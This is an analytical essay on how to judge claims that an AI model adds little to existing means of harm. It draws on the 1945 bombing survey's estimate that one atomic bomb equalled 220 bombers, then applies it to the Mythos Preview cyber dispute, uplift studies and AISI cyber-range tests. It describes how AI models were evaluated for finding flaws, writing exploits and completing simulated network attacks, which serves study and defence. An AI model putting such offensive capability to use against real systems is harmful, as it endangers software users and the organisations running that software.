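# Judging claims that an AI adds little to existing means of harm: lessons from comparing atomic and conventional bombing

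## What a claim of small added harm compares

Marginal uplift is the increase in someone's ability to cause harm with an AI model, compared with the best means they would otherwise have. The term comes up whenever a company is about to release a model that can discuss pathogens or write attack code. Much of that knowledge is already in libraries and on the internet, so the company, an outside researcher or an official may say that the model adds little. Sometimes that is right. But the claim compares the model with whatever people would use without it, and much of the trouble with such claims comes from leaving that alternative vague.

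American investigators faced a similar question in 1945, when they had to judge how much the atomic bomb added to conventional bombing. Two atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, but fleets of ordinary bombers had already burned large parts of Tokyo and dozens of other Japanese cities. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (the Survey), the official 1944–1947 study of Allied bombing of Germany and Japan, gave one well-known answer, that a single atomic bomb equalled 220 bombers. Historians have had eighty years to check such answers, far longer than anyone has had to check claims about AI. That is the main reason to return to the older case and see how people judged a new means of harm against an old one, and where they made mistakes.

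### What the claim decides

Several large developers have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards, and some of these depend on uplift. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's promise to track "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help people would not have had without the model) to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic's promise to find out whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. If the uplift is small, the model stays below such a threshold and the company can release it without the added safeguards.

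The evidence often comes from an uplift study, an experiment comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only other resources, such as the internet. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running such studies, and report that the results increasingly influence deployment decisions. At Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans before release, and the findings informed the company's choice of safeguards. The claim also matters for models used only inside the company that developed them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts negligible uplift over public models as evidence for a developer's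 safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough.

Officials also use the idea. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a public draft of voluntary guidelines, covers only the risk that a model adds and notes that bad actors may already have tools that suit them better. The release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot be reversed, and researchers have built a marginal-risk framework for deciding whether to release one.

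### Four parts of a claim

Nobody can check the claim that "this model adds little to the risk of a biological attack" unless it specifies a baseline, an actor, an outcome and a date.

The baseline is the existing means of harm against which a new one is compared. Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group the internet through an ordinary search engine. *Risk Reporting* uses other public AI models, a baseline that makes it much harder for a new model to show added harm. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 20 percent more capable than the last public one did. After five generations the attacker is about 2.5 times as capable (1.2^5), though every developer could truthfully report a small step. Some thresholds name no baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' cyberattack thresholds. Google DeepMind's measures added harm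 against a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI's two depend on what the model can do, so a model can meet OpenAI's lower threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

The comparison also depends on the actor. Novice uplift is uplift to people without training in the field, expert uplift is uplift to people who already have it, and one can rise without the other. Evaluators also have to decide who counts as a novice. Gupta and colleagues' "non-experts" in biology had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from the Washington think tank, describes each actor as starting with a partly built ladder, so the same model can supply a missing rung to one actor and nothing to another. The article is about present-day AI, but the point also applies to 1945. The United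 States already had a large bomber fleet, so a bomb worth 220 bombers replaced a raid it could have flown anyway, whereas a country with no bombers would have had no such raid to replace.

The outcomes compared differ just as much, from a clearer explanation to a better written plan to a working weapon. A model may help with the first and hardly at all with the last. In the Amazon study, some plans made with the model were rated equal to an expert's instruction, but the team confirmed material uplift over public tools only for radiological weapons.

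People most often forget the date. Gupta and colleagues note that a RAND trial that found no significant effect on biological attack planning had tested models "as of summer 2023". The baseline also changes. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried that AI is now so common in everyday work that it is hard to say what a person "without AI" has. A claim has usually gone beyond its evidence if it doesn't fit the fill-in sentence that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers for reporting a trial. The sentence has slots for the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the outcome, the counterfactual and the study period.

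### Difference, ratio and expected harm

Uplift compares an actor's chance of success with the baseline, p₀, to the chance with the model, p₁. It can be measured as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀, and the two can give opposite impressions of which increase is larger. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 triples the chance but adds only 0.2 percentage points, or 2 more successes per 1,000 attempts. A rise from 40 to 60 percent multiplies the chance by only 1.5 but adds 20 percentage points, or 200 more successes per 1,000 attempts.

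Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing performance with the model by performance without it, because the ratio allows comparison across tasks scored in different units. When the baseline is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. That sign is useful, but it doesn't show whether the new chance of success is one in two or one in a million.

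Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are a third way to express the comparison, and are easy to misread. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. That increase in odds would raise an unaided success rate of 10 percent to about 34 percent, 3.4 times as high, but a rate of 50 percent to about 82 percent, only 1.6 times as high.

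All of these describe one actor making one attempt. To get from there to harm, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four quantities:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The third term usually covers a chain of steps, all of which must work. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of the steps together, with each chance assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. If four steps have chances of 90, 90, 90 and 5 percent, the whole chain succeeds about 3.6 percent of the time. An AI that raises one of the easy steps to 99 percent increases that figure only to 4.0 percent, while one that raises the hard step to 50 percent increases it to about 36 percent.

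A model can also leave the chance of success exactly where it was and still do a lot of damage. Suppose 100 criminal gangs each attempt two computer break-ins a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Now give the gangs an AI that makes them no better at breaking in but takes over the tedious work, so that each gang tries ten times a year:

- Without the AI: 100 × 2 × 0.01 × $1 million = $2 million a year.
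- With the AI: 100 × 10 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year.

Harm has risen fivefold. An uplift study that gave each participant one attempt would correctly find a difference of zero and a ratio of 1 for what it measured. The fivefold figure is idealized, since it assumes that the extra attempts are as good as the first ones and that defenders do not react. But specialists do model increases in the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the number of actors and the attempts per actor separately, since AI may tempt new people to try as well as speed up existing actors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes cyberattack models in which AI can affect any of the four terms.

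### What "no significant difference" means

By convention, researchers call a difference between groups statistically significant if luck alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. A result that is not significant doesn't show that the model had no effect. In Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public studies, Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4 on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons has a ratio of 1.7, meaning that people with the model scored 70 percent higher than people without it. The result is labeled "not significant" because the data were too thin to rule out luck, not because the two groups scored the same.

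In an invented trial, 25 people try a task with a model and 25 try it with only the internet. Ten of the first group succeed and five of the second, so the model group's success rate is twice as high, at 40 percent compared with 20. The confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 5 percentage points worse to about 45 points better. Because that range includes zero, the researchers report no significant difference, even though it also includes an uplift of about 45 points.

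Statistical power is the chance that a study would detect an effect of a given size if the effect were real. If the model doubles success from 20 to 40 percent, a trial of this size has about a one in three chance of detecting it. Raising the power to 95 percent takes roughly 130 people in each group. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 percent with the same power takes about 3,800 in each. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in all. Samples are usually small because of cost. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, accepts that evaluators may have to use small samples but warns them against overstating the results.

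Vaccaro and colleagues want 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect that would worry anyone, because they think missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They also want an equivalence test before anyone claims safety. In such a test, researchers fix in advance the largest uplift that would not matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The invented trial would fail this test at any sensible limit. *Principles and Guidelines* instead recommends requiring much stronger evidence, a one-in-200 significance threshold, before anyone announces a new effect. With 130 people in each group, that threshold cuts the power from about 95 percent to about 77 percent. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but when the claim is that a model adds little, the error that matters is missing a real effect.

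*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should not pursue statistical power at all, because regulators are not using them to make a yes-or-no decision and would learn more from a close description of how people work with AI. That argument is fair for an exploratory study, but it is harder to accept when a company has tied its safeguards to a threshold, because the company then has a yes-or-no decision to make.

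### The Survey and its bombers

The investigators of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey worked in 1945 from ruins, records and witnesses, without a control group. The Secretary of War had established the Survey on 3 November 1944, on a directive from President Roosevelt, to study the air attack on Germany. According to the foreword of its *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), the findings were to help with the attack on Japan and with planning the future armed forces. President Truman extended the work to Japan on 15 August 1945. Civilians ran the Survey, among them the economist J. Kenneth Galbraith, but most of the staff were military, with 350 officers and 500 enlisted men alongside 300 civilians. Sixty percent of the military staff came from the Army and the rest from the Navy, and both services had a stake in what the Survey concluded about air power.

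News of the atomic bomb made the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's study of Japan more urgent, because the weapon might change the Survey's conclusions about bombing in general. More than 110 investigators, including engineers, architects, fire experts, economists and doctors, worked in both Hiroshima and Nagasaki over ten weeks from October to December 1945. In their report, *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, they said they would label conjecture as such, and they credited a separate Joint Commission with most of the medical facts.

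The Survey's staff used the ordinary bomb load of the day as their baseline. High-explosive bombs wreck buildings by blast. Incendiary bombs start fires, and an air attack meant to burn a city with them is called an incendiary raid. Fragmentation bombs burst into flying metal that kills and wounds people in the open. The B-29, a four-engined American bomber with a very long range, carried all of these and also dropped both atomic bombs. It was therefore natural to count in aircraft when making an equivalence estimate, a statement of how much of an old means would match one unit of a new one. The staff did not think in terms of the harm equation, but an estimate of this kind fills in only its last term, damage per success. It does not cover how many attacks anyone could mount.

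### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many writers distrust any comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, object that AI is a general-purpose technology that private firms lead and dozens of companies and countries are developing. Anyone can copy an openly released model, and AI has no clear line between civil and military use like the one that bomb-grade enrichment provides for uranium. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case and adds that AI is hard to detect, that it develops fast and unpredictably, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz still defends the analogy for some purposes, such as learning what will not work, but repeats warnings from historians of the subject that the past offers no direct counterfactuals and that there has been only one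 nuclear age to learn from.

Most of these objections concern copying nuclear treaties and inspectorates. They don't affect the question "compared with what?", which applies to any new means of harm. Hatz sorts the 43 works into four groups, none of which is about measuring what the bomb added to ordinary bombing. That literature therefore offers no precedent for pairing the Survey with uplift studies, and each comparison between them has to be justified separately.

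Some of the objections are valid. In 1945 one government held a handful of atomic bombs, so investigators could set aside the number of actors and attempts and concentrate on damage. A model that anyone can copy may change both of those numbers. AI also develops so quickly that a baseline can be outdated by the time a study is published, whereas the damage at Hiroshima lasted long enough to measure. The lack of counterfactuals has little effect on estimates of how many buildings burned, but it makes it much harder to judge whether Japan would have surrendered without the atomic bombs.

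## The Survey's estimate that one atomic bomb equalled 220 bombers

The *Summary Report* of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, dated 1 July 1946, states that the damage and casualties at Hiroshima "would have required 220 B-29s" if the United States had used ordinary bombs. The calculation appears in the Survey's longer report on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in a chapter titled *How the Atomic Bomb Works*. It is one paragraph of addition and division, but the staff had to choose several of the numbers, and some of those choices greatly affect the result.

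### From burned buildings to bombers

The Survey's staff knew roughly how much damage each kind of ordinary bomb did, from raids in Europe and the Pacific and from tests. For Hiroshima they worked backwards from the destruction they had found:

1. To do the same physical damage, about 1,300 tons of bombs had to land in the target area, a quarter of them high explosive and three quarters incendiary.
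2. Some bombs miss, so the planes would have had to drop 1,600 tons. That means the staff expected about 81 percent to land where they should.
3. To cause comparable casualties as well, they added 500 tons of fragmentation bombs, which brought the total to 2,100 tons.
4. At 10 tons per plane, 2,100 tons fill 210 B-29s.

For Nagasaki, the Survey estimated 900 tons of bombs, this time three quarters high explosive, plus 300 tons of fragmentation bombs. The total of 1,200 tons would have required 120 B-29s.

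Two online transcriptions of the chapter are missing some words at the first step, so the 1,300 tons seem to belong to Nagasaki. They can't, because the planes dropped only 900 tons there, and the mix matches Hiroshima's. Both transcriptions also lack Nagasaki's own figure for that step.

The *Summary Report* gives the same tonnages but lists 220 planes for Hiroshima and 125 for Nagasaki. Dividing the tonnages by the number of planes gives about 9.5 tons per plane instead of 10, so the staff probably assumed a slightly lighter load the second time, though they didn't explain the change. The difference is about 5 percent, small compared with the other uncertainties.

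A total of a few thousand tons, such as 2,100, is believable for a bomb with the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT. As Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, explained in a chapter of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the energy. By that rule, a 20,000-ton explosion reaches about 27 times as far as a one-ton explosion and covers about 740 times the area. The Survey's measurements give the atomic bomb a somewhat larger advantage than this rule does, because its blast lasted longer than that of an ordinary bomb. At Nagasaki it damaged the structure of brick buildings out to 6,000 feet on average, compared with 110 feet for a one-ton bomb. On area alone, it therefore equalled about 3,000 one-ton bombs. The same calculation with the Survey's radius for two-ton bombs gives 900 of them, or 1,800 tons.

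### What the estimate took for granted

The staff specified that the bombers would attack in daylight, in the same weather and against the same weak opposition as the two atomic raids. The bombers would also have the average accuracy achieved in the last three months of the war by the Twentieth Air Force, the American command whose B-29s bombed Japan.

Probably not all of this would have held for a large fleet. *The Effects of the Atomic Bombings*, another chapter of the Survey's report, says that the all-clear had sounded in Hiroshima 45 minutes before the explosion and that people had stopped worrying about small groups of planes. Hardly anyone had taken shelter. More than 200 bombers would have caused more alarm, and if people had taken shelter, the fleet would have needed more bombs to cause the same casualties.

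The load of 10 tons per plane also looks high. The Survey's table of actual raids lists 279 planes carrying 1,667 tons to Tokyo on 9 March 1945, or 6 tons each. The average over 93 attacks on Japanese cities was 6.5 tons per plane. At that load, 2,100 tons would have taken about 320 planes.

The number of bombers that equalled one atomic bomb also depended on how far they had to fly, because a plane that flies further carries more fuel and fewer bombs. By Brodie's account, each plane on the first B-29 raid on Japan, which flew from China in June 1944, carried thirty tons of fuel and two tons of bombs. At two tons each, the Survey's 2,100 tons would have needed 1,050 planes, while the atomic bomb needed one plane from either base.

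The same table allows a rougher check that ignores tonnage. The atomic bomb destroyed 4.7 square miles of Hiroshima. The Tokyo raid, which the staff called the most effective single attack on a city, destroyed 15.8 square miles, using about 18 planes per square mile. The average attack destroyed 1.8 square miles with 173 planes, or about 96 per square mile. Destroying 4.7 square miles would have taken about 83 planes at Tokyo's rate and about 450 at the average rate. This comparison leaves out the much higher death rate per square mile at Hiroshima. Even so, 210 looks like a sensible figure from a wide range, and a careful person could have defended one half or twice as large.

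### Nagasaki's hills

The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. It did structural damage to reinforced concrete buildings over 0.43 square miles, compared with 0.05 at Hiroshima, and also severely damaged wooden houses over a wider area. Yet the calculation equates it to 120 bombers and the Hiroshima bomb to 210.

Terrain explains why the two bombs devastated such different areas. Hiroshima was flat and roughly circular, and the bomb exploded near its centre. Hundreds of fires drew in air from all sides and became a firestorm, which burned out 4.4 square miles. Nagasaki lay in two river valleys separated by a mountain spur. The bomb exploded over one, the Urakami Valley, and the hills kept the worst of the damage there. No firestorm followed, and a change in the wind helped to control the fires. The bomb almost completely devastated 1.8 square miles, in a city whose heavily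 built-up part covered less than 4 square miles.

The Survey's staff corrected for this problem. They wrote that the area of damage would have been about five times as large on a big enough target without hills, and that matching the bomb's real power would take about 2,200 tons of high explosives and incendiaries and 500 tons of fragmentation bombs, or 270 plane loads. They didn't explain why five times the area should need only about 2.4 times the tonnage (2,200 instead of 900). Perhaps they thought a broad target would waste fewer bombs than a narrow valley. If the tonnage had risen in proportion to the area, the estimate would have been closer to 500 planes.

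Both Nagasaki figures are legitimate. The first, 120 planes, is the number needed to repeat the damage the bomb did to one valley on 9 August. The second, 270, is an estimate of what the bomb could do where hills did not limit the damage, so a planner would need it for the next city unless that city was also hilly.

### Brodie's 500 Hiroshimas

People often set Brodie's argument against the Survey's number, but his draft is dated 15 February 1946, more than four months before the *Summary Report*. He was answering officers of the Army Air Forces who wanted to "deflate" the atomic bomb. They had told the press that two days of routine bombing could have done the same to Hiroshima. (The aviation writer Alexander de Seversky made a similar claim, with 200 bombers.)

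Brodie agreed with them about Hiroshima. He put the force needed at 500 bombers or more, over twice the Survey's later figure. But he wrote that if those 500 bombers carried atomic bombs, they would be "physically capable of destroying 500 or more Hiroshimas" in the same two days.

The officers had counted the planes needed to ruin one city, which were 500 with conventional bombs or one with an atomic bomb. Brodie counted the cities that 500 planes could ruin, and found that atomic bombs raised the number from one to 500. The ratio is 500 to 1 either way, but the two calculations differ in how they assume people will behave once they have the new weapon. The officers' version suggests that the air force will still destroy only one city and leave 499 crews at home, which air forces don't usually do. In terms of expected harm, the officers had held the number of attacks constant, while Brodie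 let it rise.

His count also has limits. It assumes 500 atomic bombs, but he acknowledged that very few existed in August 1945. When bombs are that scarce, extra planes to carry them add nothing, so the officers' way of counting is closer to what the United States could actually have done that month. His count also assumes 500 cities worth destroying. Brodie counted 92 American cities with 100,000 people or more, and expected the returns from further bombs to fall steeply once cities of that size were gone. So 500 Hiroshimas is an upper limit, which an air force can approach only as its stock of bombs grows and while it still has targets.

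Similar limits apply to the hypothetical criminal gangs whose AI let them attempt five times as many break-ins. If tedious work had held the gangs back, attacks may rise fivefold, but if there were few targets worth attacking, the number may hardly change.

### The first bomb and the next one

The price of an atomic bomb is similarly hard to state, because it depends on whether the cost of learning to make one is included. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, had cost about $2 billion by August 1945. Brodie reprinted a breakdown that its director, Major General Leslie Groves, gave to a Senate committee, with about $1,595 million for capital investment, mostly factories, and $405 million for operating costs. Brodie did not know how many bombs existed, but he calculated that if there were 20, each had cost $100 million, about as much as a battleship.

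The next bombs would be far cheaper, since the factories already existed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, estimated that each would cost about $1 million even if production did not improve. That was less than the price of two B-17s, which were older and smaller than the B-29.

Oppenheimer also told senators in December 1945 that he had seen an estimate of $10 a pound for delivering explosive on the enemy by ordinary bombing (testimony posted by the bookseller Ptak, 2019). He would not vouch for the estimate but did not think it crazy. At that price, delivering the Survey's 2,100 tons, or 4.2 million pounds, would have cost $42 million.

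| Way of doing Hiroshima's damage | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bombs, at $10 a pound | $42 million |
| One of 20 atomic bombs, development included | $100 million |
| One further atomic bomb, factories already built | $1 million |

The atomic bomb cost more than twice as much as the fleet it replaced if development is included, and about a fortieth as much if it isn't. Oppenheimer's estimate that atomic weapons were 10 to 100 times cheaper to deliver fits only the cost of further bombs. On these numbers, the whole programme would have matched conventional bombing in damage per dollar after about 50 bombs. These figures are rough, because the $1 million leaves out the plane and crew, and nobody has shown exactly what the $10 a pound covered. The cost of developing the B-29 doesn't separate the two methods, because both used it.

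The relevant price depends on who is deciding. The United States had already spent the $2 billion, so only the cost of the next bomb mattered to its planners. A country without bomb factories still had to pay for them first.

### Counting bombs per city

American planners were counting in atomic bombs well before the Survey published its estimate in bombers. On 15 September 1945, a month after Japan's surrender, Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces sent Groves a draft study of how many atomic bombs the country should stockpile. The draft and the reply by Groves (1945) survive in *Correspondence (“Top Secret”) of the Manhattan Engineer District, 1942-1946*.

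Norstad's staff listed 66 Soviet cities of strategic importance and assumed that each bomb would destroy about four square miles. They thought three well-placed bombs would throw a modern city of any size into chaos, but they allowed up to six to destroy the largest city completely and fewer for small ones. They assigned 39 bombs to the 15 most important cities and 204 to all 66. They added 10 bombs for enemy bases and 10 for isolating battlefields to each total, which made 59 and 224. They expected to lose 35 percent of the bombers and expected about a quarter of the remaining bombs to fall too far from their targets, leaving 48 percent effective. Dividing the totals by 0.48 gave a minimum stock of 123 bombs and an ideal stock of 466.

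Groves replied on 26 September that the numbers were too high because the staff should have assumed at least twice the area of destruction per bomb. He argued that Nagasaki had suffered less only because its site and shape did not suit the weapon. He made this point months before the Survey published its correction. He also argued that a bomb did not have to flatten everything. "Hiroshima no longer exists as a city," he wrote, although many of its concrete frames were still standing.

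Norstad's staff had also fixed an outcome and counted inputs, as the Survey's staff later did, so that way of counting is not wrong in itself. But the outcome Norstad's staff fixed was the destruction of 66 cities at the start of a war. At the Survey's rate of 210 planes per bomb, 204 bombs correspond to about 43,000 loaded B-29s, more than 150 times the force that burned Tokyo. Ordinary bombers could have done the same damage to one city, and using them that way was fairly practical, but no air force could have sent enough of them to destroy 66 cities at once. Norstad's staff wrote that the weapon could not count as "just another bomb". In the same months, other officers of their service were telling reporters nearly the opposite.

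### The number without its conditions

The Survey's staff applied the figure of 220 bombers only to the damage at Hiroshima, and gave the conditions of weather, opposition and accuracy in the same paragraph. A few pages later in the *Summary Report*, they estimated that the atomic bomb multiplied a single bomber's destructive power by between 50 and 250, depending on the target. They said this assumed control of the air and enough atomic bombs. In a calculation like Brodie's, they wrote that with enough atomic bombs, the B-29s already based in the Mariana Islands could have destroyed every Japanese city of more than 30,000 people in a single day.

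Most of the error therefore lies with people who repeat, without qualification, that one atomic bomb equalled 220 bombers. They treat an estimate about one flat city on one clear morning as a property of the weapon, and they leave out what the same bombers could have done with more atomic bombs.

The staff did make the mistake easier. They printed 220 with no range, though their own table of raids supports a wide one. In the *Summary Report*, they followed the 220 with 125 planes for Nagasaki instead of the corrected figure of 270, so a reader who looks only at that passage would conclude that the Nagasaki bomb was weaker than the Hiroshima bomb, when it was stronger. They put the sentence about destroying every city in a day under a recommendation for more military research, six pages after the widely quoted 220.

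## Cyberattacks: whether frontier models add anything to older tools and smaller models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic released it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers instead of the public. Within two days AISLE, a firm that uses AI to find and repair software flaws, replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis. The dispute has the same form as the one over Hiroshima, because each side held part of the task fixed and compared the rest.

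Judging what a frontier model adds to cyberattacks involves two baselines. One is what attackers could do with older tools, such as the scanning and break-in software that hackers have had for years, and the other is what they could do with smaller AI models that anyone can already download. A new model might add a great deal to the older tools and almost nothing to the smaller models.

### Anthropic's evidence

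Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the search in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel on different files, running the program to test for suspected flaws, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. The model found almost all the flaws without human help after the first request.

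After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. Mythos differed most from Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at this step. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus wrote two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos wrote 181. In another test, the researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-level scale. Opus's highest result was level 3, which it reached once. Mythos reached level 5, full control, on ten fully patched programs.

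Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This suggests that Mythos helps novices, but it is an anecdote about professional engineers, with no comparison group.

Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because developers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret until they were fixed. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it had them. It also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues calculate that, if this rate holds for the remaining reports, Mythos had found over a thousand more critical flaws. But the rate may not hold, because Anthropic sent the contractors the flaws that looked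 most severe first, so the 198 were not a random sample.

### AISLE's reply

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and showed eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, only the relevant piece of code. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Results varied widely on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. One model explained it completely and another in part, but a third declared the code sound.

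After publication a reader, Chase Brower, tried the *repaired* FreeBSD code on one of the small models, which still reported a flaw. Fort then ran both versions through most of the models, usually three times each. Every model found the flaw whenever it was there, but most also found it when it wasn't:

| Model | Repaired FreeBSD code correctly called safe | Fort's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
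| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not tested | C+ |

The models raised false alarms in 13 of 19 runs on safe code. False alarms matter much more to someone searching for a flaw than to someone who already knows where it is. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code) and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 10 but also flags 13 in 19 of the sound ones would produce about 6,800 false alarms. The repaired function was an unusually hard case because it looks almost exactly like the faulty one, but even a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would produce about 500 false alarms alongside the 10 real flaws. The one model with a perfect score had only three runs, too few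 to rule out a false-alarm rate above one half. It also wrongly called the safe code in a simple textbook exercise critically flawed.

Fort's test fixed where the models would look, and sometimes also the kind of error they would consider. It did not test whether they could search a whole program, run code or complete an attack. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in an unaided search. The officers whom Brodie answered had similarly treated the city as fixed.

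The prices differ for the same reason. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Fort's small models cost even less to use because Anthropic had already paid for the search.

Fort answers that a good system narrows the search before any model judges a piece of code, and that cheap models can scan everything while other parts of the system weed out their mistakes. AISLE's record makes this plausible. Since mid-2025 it has found more than 180 flaws, confirmed by outsiders, in over 30 software projects. In a later article, AISLE counted public credits for FreeBSD flaws in one release cycle and found three for itself and three for Anthropic. But AISLE's results came from a whole system that specialists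 built, using a range of models that included Anthropic's. They show that experts could already find serious flaws at some scale without Mythos, but are little evidence of what small models can do for a novice. The tally also omits how much time and money each side spent, and both may have had findings they couldn't yet publish.

### Where each side was right

Fort's evidence supports only the claim that other models could also recognise some of these flaws. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Mythos was far better than the company's previous model at writing exploits when both had the same simple set-up. Both claims can be true. The dispute arose because readers took Fort's result to mean that Mythos added little, and Anthropic's to mean that nobody else could do such work. The Decoder reports that a second firm, Vidoc Security, also challenged the idea that only Mythos could do it, using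 GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with a freely available coding agent. Those were large commercial models, so Vidoc's work doesn't support the claim that small models can do the same.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos could combine flaws into complete attacks, not just recognize them. On the hardest step of the FreeBSD attack, none of Fort's models reached the solution that Mythos had found. Several suggested alternatives, but Fort did not test whether they would work. Fort accepts that developing exploits may depend more on frontier models, but considers exploits less important for defenders, who mainly need to find and repair flaws. That is reasonable for a company choosing a security product, but an official deciding whether to worry about attackers has to consider exploits too.

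Anthropic also had no published limit against which to judge Mythos. Anterola and colleagues note that its February 2026 safety policy had dropped cyberattacks as a category, and that the company had never set a threshold for them. Anthropic therefore restricted Mythos based on a judgement about its capability, and AISLE had no official baseline to contest.

### Tests of a whole attack

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges to test whether a model can complete a long attack alone, which Fort's test left out. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a company network that takes 32 steps to overcome and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April, Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged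 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the range, in 2 of 10 attempts, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) warned that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos in 6 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

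AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run:

| Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
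| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the early figures don't justify ranking Mythos above GPT-5.5. The Zero Energy results are much clearer. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true rate of at least about 74 percent, and an older OpenAI model had failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

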